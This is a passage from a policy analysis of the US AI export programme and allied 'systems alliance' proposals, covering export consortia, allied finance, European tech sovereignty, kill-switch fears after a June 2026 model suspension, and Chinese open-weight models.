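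His second request was to admit allied companies and components by standards rather than nationality. A Korean network supplier, for instance, would qualify by meeting requirements on cybersecurity, interoperability, auditing and export controls. The agency instead favoured American suppliers for the two most valuable layers, hardware and AI models. It presumes that a package qualifies if at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value comes from American manufacturing, and the model's owner must normally be at least 51 per cent American. The hardware test could be hard to meet because America's best chips come from Taiwan, but falling short does not automatically disqualify a package. Allied companies can freely supply the data, security and application layers, where the agency bars only companies tied to "countries of concern" such as China. A package can also include a French open-weight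 model if an American company adapts, secures and supports it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a package for Indonesia contains $200 million of hardware. To meet the presumption, at least $102 million should come from American manufacturing. A Finnish company could supply the network and a Japanese company the cooling, for up to $98 million together. Neither could be the largest supplier in the hardware layer, because the agency makes exceptions only for "National Champion Enterprises" and lets a foreign champion lead only in packages for its own country.

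Kennedy also asked for a trusted-partner tier, with five criteria:

- maturity in cybersecurity
- honest procurement
- cooperation on export controls
- protection of intellectual property
- enforceable rules for governing the technology, including the right to audit it

Countries that qualified could get faster licences, priority for financing, standard technical help and simpler compliance. The criteria are close to the Club for Good's conditions but don't include democracy. Kennedy set no thresholds and did not say who would judge whether countries met the criteria. Judging would take most of the effort, since almost any government can promise honest procurement. The agency's call for proposals rewards approved packages and has no such tier for countries.

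### Whose money?

Kennedy's proposal on finance is more original. If a country's companies supply part of an American package, he wants its government to also contribute development finance, export credit and aid. (An export credit agency makes or insures loans that help foreign buyers purchase from its home country's companies.) If a package for Kenya combined American servers with Nokia equipment, Finland's agency would lend alongside the American one.

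This suits the agencies, which exist to help their own exporters, and it might bring the total closer to what a Chinese state bank can offer. It would not make the loans cheap, because the United States, the EU, Japan and several other countries have agreed through the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, to limit how generous their official export loans can be. China is not part of that agreement. Kennedy asked for money on "competitive timelines" but did not say who should take the loss when a borrower fails to pay. Botting argued that taxpayers should, because a small loss to them would cost less than losing the market. For a limited period, he wanted Washington to back loans that fail normal commercial tests if the alternative is a Chinese foothold.

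The American government has taken some steps towards this. At India's AI summit in February 2026, it announced a Treasury fund at the World Bank to help countries adopt AI, along with new programmes at several American lenders, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In May the American export credit agency, EXIM (2026), launched a scheme for AI exports that the Commerce Department has approved. EXIM says the scheme, now called ExportSI, can count some foreign content towards what the bank will finance, which would help the kind of mixed package Kennedy wants. But the scheme loosens the conditions on American money, and Kennedy had asked for allied money as well.

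### Avoiding lock-in

Kennedy wanted every consortium to show how a buyer could replace its chips, cloud services, network or model with another supplier's. The call for proposals does not require this, though a customer may buy only some of the layers.

Kennedy does not reconcile this with the same filing's claim that installations are "the decisive metric of long-term influence". If American systems are easy to replace, the influence lasts only as long as customers are satisfied, and a Chinese supplier can compete again for the next contract. Kennedy could reply that easy exit would persuade a wary government to sign. That is probably right, but it means giving up some of the same leverage that he warns China is acquiring.

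To deal with reluctant buyers, CCIA (2025), a trade association whose members include Google and Amazon, wanted the programme to help American firms with regulatory barriers abroad. It put advanced allied economies such as the EU, Britain and Japan first among the markets it named, followed by regional hubs and then emerging markets willing to address such barriers. Kennedy's version would be much easier for a European official to accept. He chose markets by their importance to security and supply chains and by their energy supply, and he wanted host governments to set data and auditing requirements that American firms would have to meet.

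IFP, an innovation policy think tank, suggested offering data centres inside the buyer's country and confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data even while a chip is processing it. This suggestion is more concrete than anything Kennedy proposed on data protection, but it would not help local companies that want a share of the business.

### 78 proposals, 33 packages

The programme has two kinds of consortia. A pre-set consortium is a standing team that covers all five layers (hardware, data, models, security and applications) and can apply without a buyer. American diplomats then offer its package to foreign customers as part of a menu. An on-demand consortium forms around one opportunity, such as a ministry's tender for a secure cloud, and supplies only the layers the job requires.

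The Commerce Department received 78 applications for the first kind between 1 April and 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected. Officials also worried that they had too few staff for the work. *Give the AI Export Program What It Needs to Win*, an essay from the NYU Development Research Institute, calls the response "a remarkable show of private-sector readiness", since many of the firms normally sell separate or even competing products.

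The Commerce Department named the first 33 packages on 16 November, as Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. Approval brings diplomatic help, faster licence reviews and priority referrals for federal finance, but it doesn't guarantee a licence or a loan. Applications for on-demand consortia opened on 30 November.

Kennedy had warned that the programme would fail if American procedures were slower than those of subsidised Chinese competitors. Under the department's timetable, a complete application that arrived on the last day should have had an answer by about 20 September, but the first names came eight weeks later. That delay isn't disastrous for a new programme, but Chinese bidders will not wait for it to end.

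Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* raised the more serious concern in June that the government might mostly take credit for deals that American firms would have closed anyway. Salesforce, for example, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so its next foreign contract will be weak evidence that the programme works. Better evidence would be a customer that had been leaning towards a Chinese offer and changed its mind because of American finance or a faster licence. By early December the packages had been available for less than three weeks, too short a time to expect many such cases.

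The U.S. Commerce Department's agreement with Qatar does not settle the matter either. In November the department announced in *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) that it would allow exports to Qatar of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars. Qatar has plenty of energy, one of Kennedy's criteria for an early market, but it is also a monarchy rich enough to buy what it wants. The hard cases in Kennedy's April essay on the programme were countries where AI competes with power lines and phone networks for scarce capital, and where an affordable model with good support matters more than the most advanced one.

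### Where Pax Silica fits

The State Department runs a parallel effort, Pax Silica, which it launched in 2025 to coordinate allied policy on the supply chains behind AI. Jeffrey Kucik, a fellow at Kennedy's initiative, gives his own account of how the two fit together in *Building Trusted AI Ecosystems* (2026). He says the export programme works from the bottom up, with companies putting together things to sell, while Pax Silica works from the top down, with governments agreeing on minerals, chips, energy, investment screening and security standards. One ally might process minerals, another do research on semiconductors, and another supply renewable power for data centres.

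Pax Silica has grown quickly. The State Department announced new initiatives to expand it in June 2026 (Combs, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026), and in August it began a scheme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). Kucik worries that a European ministry could find itself talking to the State Department about Pax Silica and the Commerce Department about the export programme, with neither department aware of what the other has offered. The two programmes also put allies in different political positions, since an ally in Pax Silica has something the United States needs, while in the export programme it is more often the buyer.

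### Japan first, then the Quad and the G7

Kennedy's model for a more equal relationship is Japan. Previously, the United States provided security and Japan provided economic strength and technology. Kennedy (2026) argues in *The U.S.–Japan Alliance Must Become a Systems Alliance* that the two countries should now also build, finance and secure things together. He wrote it after President Trump and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had discussed tariffs and investment, and he saw the outline of such an alliance in what they agreed.

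Kennedy puts co-production first, with Japanese companies making chips, batteries and cars in the United States and the two countries making missiles together. He argues that in a long war, how fast allies can replace weapons may matter more than how good the weapons are. He also thinks observers have underrated an agreement to build a secure Japanese government cloud that can work with American systems. Over time, the cloud could let the two governments share more intelligence, and it would help in disasters and cyber attacks. The two countries would also research AI, high-performance computing and quantum technology together, and cooperate on medicines, space and critical minerals.

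The two countries would then offer a shared AI stack to the undecided countries of the Global Middle. The export programme's rules limit this, because a Japanese company can lead the hardware layer or provide its own closed model only in a package for Japan. In Indonesia or Kenya, it would have to supply a smaller part of an American offer. Japan could still contribute money, applications and equipment, but the result would look more like an American product with Japanese parts than the joint product Kennedy describes.

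The co-production he praises is also lopsided. He says Japanese firms invest in America partly because access to its market increasingly depends on such investment. He asks both countries not to see this as a concession to protectionism, but Japan may still see it that way. Kennedy does warn that indiscriminate tariffs on allies weaken trust, and that purely national industrial policies would break up the supply chains he wants to connect.

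He hopes to extend the arrangement through the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) and the G7 group of rich democracies. He says the Quad must not "drift" and should help align technology standards, infrastructure finance, maritime security and supply chains across the region. He thinks the G7 should stay united but build closer links with undecided countries. His aim is to form coalitions that can get things done rather than "to create ever-larger clubs."

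The essay offers little more on either group. It proposes no project, budget or timetable for the Quad, and it does not mention India, the only member without a defence treaty with the United States. The omission matters because India's cooperation is the hardest to secure. India was due to host the Quad's leaders in 2025, but the summit did not take place that year, and in August Washington raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 per cent. Kennedy's other work treats India mainly as a partner to win and a market that shut out Huawei. He has said much less about what India would build with the other three members, or why a government that values its independence would want to align its standards with theirs.

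### Customers or partners?

Kucik raises the most awkward objection to the plan. European governments, he writes, may wonder whether Washington is asking them to buy American technology and adjust their rules to it for only a small share of the profits. He proposes bringing European firms into the consortia, investing jointly and doing research together. Europe is strong in industrial software, digital identity and privacy-protecting technology, so its firms would have real work to do.

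Kennedy had answered much of this in his filing six months earlier. Allied firms would join as "integrated delivery partners", with contracts setting out their duties. Host governments would state their needs on data, auditing and critical infrastructure, and buyers could replace any layer they disliked. He also made a self-interested case for including local companies, arguing that leaving them out slows adoption and loses installations.

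This would give allies a share of the sales but little say over the rules. In the filing, allied components have to meet "U.S.-defined standards", and the Commerce Department chooses the packages. Kennedy wanted host governments to have a "defined but limited role", which is reasonable if the aim is to keep politicians from picking suppliers. But that role is much smaller than the shared rule-making of his Digital Steel Accord, which the filing does not mention. The November chip rule shows why the difference matters. It took effect on the day it was published, and the five countries it singled out could comment only afterwards, in the same 60-day period as everyone else.

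The Commerce Department could meet part of the objection without a treaty by letting national champions lead packages outside their own countries. A Japanese or Korean company could then head a bid in Jakarta that includes American chips, and its government would have a much better reason to help pay.

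## Would allies and undecided countries take part?

The governments Kennedy wants in his alliance have good reasons to hesitate. The main one is "coercive dependency", which includes the fear that a foreign government holds a "kill switch" over the systems a country runs on. Kennedy raised this risk himself when he opened a roundtable in Washington on 4 June 2026. He said democracies also risk fragmentation, because if each one builds its own clouds and writes its own standards, all of them pay more, deploy more slowly and lose the scale they need to compete.

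Kennedy offered two terms for the middle ground. Operational sovereignty is a country's ability to keep its digital systems running and under its control while relying on foreign suppliers. Trusted interdependence is mutual reliance among allies, with safeguards that stop any of them from using it to coerce the others.

### A health service on an American cloud

Suppose a European health ministry keeps its patient records and appointment system on an American cloud. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, distinguishes two powers the US government would have over the ministry. It could use sanctions or export controls to make the supplier stop the service (the kill switch), and laws such as the CLOUD Act to make the supplier hand over data held abroad (the long arm).

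The ministry gains operational sovereignty by preparing for both. It can hold its own encryption keys, so that a demand for stored records produces only scrambled files, although encryption protects data less well while software is using it. It can also keep a second copy of the records elsewhere and rehearse a move to another supplier. American companies sell some of this protection. Amazon has a European cloud that EU residents operate, and Microsoft has promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners can use if it has to stop service. But a sanctions order overrides any contract, so these measures can slow and soften a cutoff but not prevent it.

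Trusted interdependence therefore needs a commitment from Washington. Chavez would let the United States cut off an ally only for listed reasons, such as evading sanctions or stealing model weights, and normally only after notice and a chance to fix the problem. Hospitals and other essential services would keep running. He wants Congress eventually to put the limits into law, because a president can withdraw a promise overnight. He considers American AI agreements with the United Arab Emirates the closest precedent, though their terms so far mostly protect American technology from diversion. GPS is a more limited precedent. The United States stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 and committed in 2007 to building future satellites that cannot degrade it.

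An invented example shows why the middle ground is attractive. The American cloud costs the ministry €100 million a year, and a sudden cutoff would do €2 billion of damage. A tested back-up costs another €10 million a year and reduces the damage to €200 million. A European cloud costs €130 million a year and, for simplicity, carries no risk of an American cutoff. The back-up is worth buying if the annual chance of a cutoff exceeds about 0.6 per cent (10 ÷ 1,800). With the back-up in place, the European cloud is worth its extra €20 million only if that chance exceeds 10 per cent (20 ÷ 200). The choice therefore depends on the ministry's political judgment of how reliable Washington is.

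### The "sovereignty trap"

*The Sovereignty Trap and Other Lessons* (Kennedy, Botting and Kucik, 2026) summarises the roundtable without attributing any view to a speaker. Its arguments and figures are therefore participants' claims, and Kennedy may not share all of them.

A country that tries to build a complete AI stack of its own could spend a decade recreating what others already have. Participants thought Europe should use its strengths in telecoms, robotics and advanced manufacturing, and adopt existing AI tools quickly. Helberg, the US under secretary of state in charge of Pax Silica, makes much the same case in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. When 5G arrived, he writes, America had no national champion to build the radio equipment, so it bought from trusted allies and built the software and cloud services on top. The example is a good one, but those allies, Finland and Sweden, had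 given Washington no reason to fear losing service.

The summary also contains evidence that Europe is avoiding this trap. Participants said the EU's strictest requirements would apply to only a small share of cloud use, mostly in defence, which is some way short of a complete European stack.

Two of the participants' figures should be treated with caution, and the summary gives no source for either. One participant said that alignment with Chinese-built infrastructure had already closed off about half of the global market. The other figure, that the allied democracies account for around 30 per cent of world consumption, looks too low. At market exchange rates, the United States alone accounts for close to a third of the world's household spending, and adding the EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia brings the share to well over half. Thirty per cent would be roughly right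 for the allies without the United States.

The claim about half the market is harder to check because the summary does not define the market. The research firm Dell'Oro has put Huawei and ZTE's combined share of world telecoms equipment sales at about 40 per cent, but a large part of that is in China. If the participants' two figures measured the same market, only about a fifth of it would still be open to contest, leaving much less of the market to win in the Global Middle than Kennedy usually suggests.

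### Europe's case for independence

Amazon, Google and Microsoft together hold about 70 per cent of the European cloud market, according to the Centre for European Reform, while European firms' share has fallen by about half since 2017, from nearly 30 per cent. European officials can also point to the case of Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. Chavez recounts that Microsoft later corrected that testimony, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely.

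On 3 June 2026, the day before Kennedy's roundtable, the European Commission published *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026). The central proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would sort cloud and AI services into four levels. The lowest requires infrastructure inside the EU, and the highest requires control of the whole supply chain, free of interference from other countries. Public bodies would have to use services from the higher levels for sensitive work. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* points out that Europe is now applying to American suppliers the kind of "de-risking" that Western analysts had long urged against Huawei.

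According to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), the Commission hopes to mobilise €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €120 billion for chips, €100 billion for cloud services, AI and very large computing centres combined, and €2 billion for open-source software. Most of these figures are targets for combined public and private investment, not sums that governments have agreed to spend. They add up to €422 billion at most, since some may overlap. The German Marshall Fund's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership* estimates that European tech sovereignty could cost more than €4 trillion, about ten times as much, so the Commission's plan would fall well short of independence.

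Some Europeans want to go further. *Get over your X*, from the European foreign policy think tank ECFR, sets out a plan to escape American technology, even if Europe has to make concessions to Washington along the way. Ballesteros and Lundblad's more modest *Keeping Europe’s Technological Choices Open* (2026) argues that Europe should build enough capacity now to have real choices later, which is close to what Kennedy means by operational sovereignty.

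Chavez's practical objection to the Commission's plan is that a European-owned cloud may still run on American chips, software and updates, so changing the owner does not remove the American ability to cut off service. ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall* adds that the law could keep the best American AI out of the public services that need it most. Both points are sound, but they are reasons for Washington to limit its own power, which Europeans cannot force it to do.

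### The June cutoff

On 12 June, the American company Anthropic disabled its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models for all customers, three days after releasing them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals. Chow (2026) wrote in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and fixable. Chavez says this was the first time Washington had used export controls to pull a working AI model off the market. Washington had reversed the order by 9 July.

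The Commission objected within two days (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). According to Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026), allied leaders then arrived at their summit unsettled and discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to the most advanced American models.

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks Europeans overreacted. He sees the order as a knee-jerk response to a security problem, and argues that a government that wanted to coerce its allies would choose something less damaging to its own companies. He is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost the models too. But that offers little comfort to a hospital that had built a service on one of them, because staying on good terms with Washington would not have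 prevented the cutoff. The order came eight days after the roundtable, whose participants had leaned towards treating fragmentation as the more urgent danger. The roundtable summary, published on 23 June, does not mention the order.

On the day the summary appeared, the EU joined Pax Silica. Reiners reports that guaranteed access to American chips and models was the top request of Roberto Viola, the Commission official who signed for the EU, and that he did not get even an informal promise. The United Arab Emirates has a promise of continued chip supplies, which American officials have called "ironclad" as long as it keeps to agreed security terms. The promise is not a law, but it shows that Washington can offer a partner such an assurance. It would be odd for an alliance of democracies to give it to a Gulf monarchy and refuse it to the EU.

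### Tariffs and mixed signals

Kennedy has warned, in mild terms, that indiscriminate tariffs on allies weaken trust. His colleagues were blunter in *360° View of Alliances* (Kennedy, Haar and colleagues, 2025). Jeffrey Kucik wrote that a new isolationism had made treaties a lower priority than tariffs, and Keith Rockwell described European and Asian leaders giving in to "White House browbeating". Botting argued in September 2025 that when American leaders question NATO, allies hedge, and building their digital systems on American technology feels riskier.

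Washington has also tied tariffs to digital rules. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, hinted that the United States would cut its 50 per cent tariffs on steel and aluminium only if the EU relaxed its digital regulations, according to Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*. The EU regards this as a breach of its July 2025 trade truce with the United States. Trusted interdependence is supposed to prevent this kind of pressure, in which a country uses a partner's dependence in one area to extract concessions in another.

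In February 2026 the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to fight other countries' data sovereignty and localisation rules (Görgen, 2026, *How Trump's Data Regulation Crackdown Undermines Digital Sovereignty*). That same month, at India's AI summit, the White House promoted American technology as a route to AI sovereignty. Indian or Brazilian officials could reasonably be unsure which policy applied to their countries.

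### Why undecided countries deal with both sides

Most of Southeast Asia would prefer not to choose between the United States and China. The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore surveys officials, researchers and business people across the region every year. When asked which side ASEAN, the regional bloc, should take if it had to choose, a narrow majority picked China in 2024 and the United States in 2025. When the 2024 survey included other options, such as strengthening ASEAN's own unity, fewer than one in ten said the region must side with one of the two powers.

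American cloud companies and China's ByteDance have both invested heavily in data centres in Malaysia. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei chips and DeepSeek's model, and her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei within about a day. A country that deals with both sides gets investment from each and has a second supplier if one raises its prices or cuts off service. A government that joined Kennedy's Club for Good would lose some of that bargaining power, so the club's benefits would have to be worth more than what it gave up.

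Kennedy understands much of what these countries want. In April 2026, he wrote that they want control over their data and work for local firms as well as affordable models, and he called such demands a condition for systems that last. His colleagues Kucik and Botting go further in *The Architecture of Trust* (2026), accepting that undecided countries will keep mixing suppliers and that a wholly Western system is not a feasible goal. Working with such mixed systems is a more realistic aim than making countries choose between two camps, and it would make exclusive membership conditions harder to justify.

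### Chinese open-weight models

Open-weight models suit countries in this position because local developers can adapt them to local needs. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected this to appeal to African developers, and saw DeepSeek's success on a limited budget as encouragement for African governments that had heard such efforts were hopeless. *Appropriate Technology for the Digital Age* (2025), a paper on the Thai foreign ministry's website, argues that products designed for China's own development problems often fit other developing countries better. After June 2026, open-weight models became attractive for another reason, which is that no government can remotely switch off a model already on a ministry's own servers.

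Even close American partners use Chinese AI models. In late 2025, Singapore, which signed the Pax Silica declaration, released a version of its national language model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Participants in Kennedy's roundtable said that researchers in some allied countries were turning to Chinese models because they could find no competitive, trusted alternative at the same cost.

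Estimates of total use are less reliable. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, wrote that Chinese open models accounted for nearly 30 per cent of global AI use by late 2025. That figure appears to come from a study of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Chinese open models came close to 30 per cent of use on OpenRouter in some weeks but averaged about 13 per cent over the year. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch models, so the share across all AI use was probably lower.

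American companies are adopting Chinese models too. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that start-ups and large firms were choosing them because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called the trend a security risk and recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If even American firms choose Chinese models for their price and quality, an appeal to shared values is unlikely to dissuade a government such as Kenya's from using them.

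### What became of the trusted open model?

At Harvard in April 2025, Kennedy said the United States should explore an open model of its own that is "safe by design" and has a transparent training process. He noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and former Google chief Eric Schmidt had urged something similar, and he suggested building it on Meta's Llama.

Part of this happened quickly. Digital Watch's *The strategic shift toward open-source AI* records that the Trump administration endorsed open-source AI as a national priority that July. In August, OpenAI released two open-weight models. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open. The results so far are mainly separate company releases, with no joint allied model. In November 2026 the House chairs were still calling for stronger American open models.

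The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Kennedy's plan. An open model would do the most to ease fears of a kill switch, but the allies could not reserve it for members of a club, and Chinese companies could download it too. No one could recall it if a serious flaw appeared. Washington withdrew two closed models over a reported way around their safeguards, so it would be unlikely to welcome the open release of a similarly powerful model. A trusted open model would probably have to be somewhat less capable than the most advanced models. Such a model may be good enough for the buyers Kennedy described in April, provided it matches the Chinese models on price and quality.

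### Rival views of bloc-building

Some analysts think the burdens of American alliances outweigh the benefits. Doug Bandow, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in Brookings' *Are America's alliances a source of strength or a burden* that they extend Washington's reach while making America less safe. He adds that allies would bring firepower to a war with China if they joined, but might well stay out to avoid the pain and China's lasting enmity. Kennedy's reply, in his 2025 essay on alliances, is that they bring the United States markets, supply chains and legitimacy as well as military help. This does not address the danger of being drawn into a war. A better reply would be that an agreement on data or cloud security obliges nobody to fight, but that would not cover his whole programme, because the systems alliance he wants with Japan includes building missiles.

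Others doubt that a Western technology bloc would hold together. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of what allies contribute warns that Japan, for example, can worry about China without adopting Washington's preferred strategy. Reiners reports that the EU and Canada are already looking to combine their bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. Kennedy has addressed these doubts. He told the June roundtable that neither full sovereignty nor full interdependence was realistic, and in his filing on the export programme he wanted host governments to set data and auditing requirements.

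Kennedy could also point to Pax Silica, which the EU joined despite its complaints, and to growing European alarm about Chinese imports. But France dropped its objections to joining only after informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American chip export controls, including those on the Dutch machines that make advanced chips. The Club for Good would ask its members to align their export controls. Allies may stay in a bloc with few obligations, but it would be weaker than the one Kennedy has designed.

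Another group wants governments to work with China on the dangers of AI. Chinese and Western scientists, among them Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Venice in September 2024 and called for states to treat AI safety as a global public good. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kennedy does not reply directly to this group in his essays and speeches on the alliance. A reply could draw on his account of his first year in Congress, when he hoped that trade and the internet would make China freer, and was disappointed. The roundtable participants' sharp criticism of "doomerism" does not answer the group either, since it was mostly about which messages voters will support.

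The lesson from trade is a poor guide to whether rivals can agree on limits. Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear weapons without expecting to become more alike, because both wanted to avoid nuclear war and each could check much of what the other did. Nothing in Kennedy's plan rules out similar talks with Beijing, and a united group of allies might bargain better than any of them could alone. Verification is the harder problem, because inspectors can count missile silos far more easily than they can see what a company is training in a data centre.
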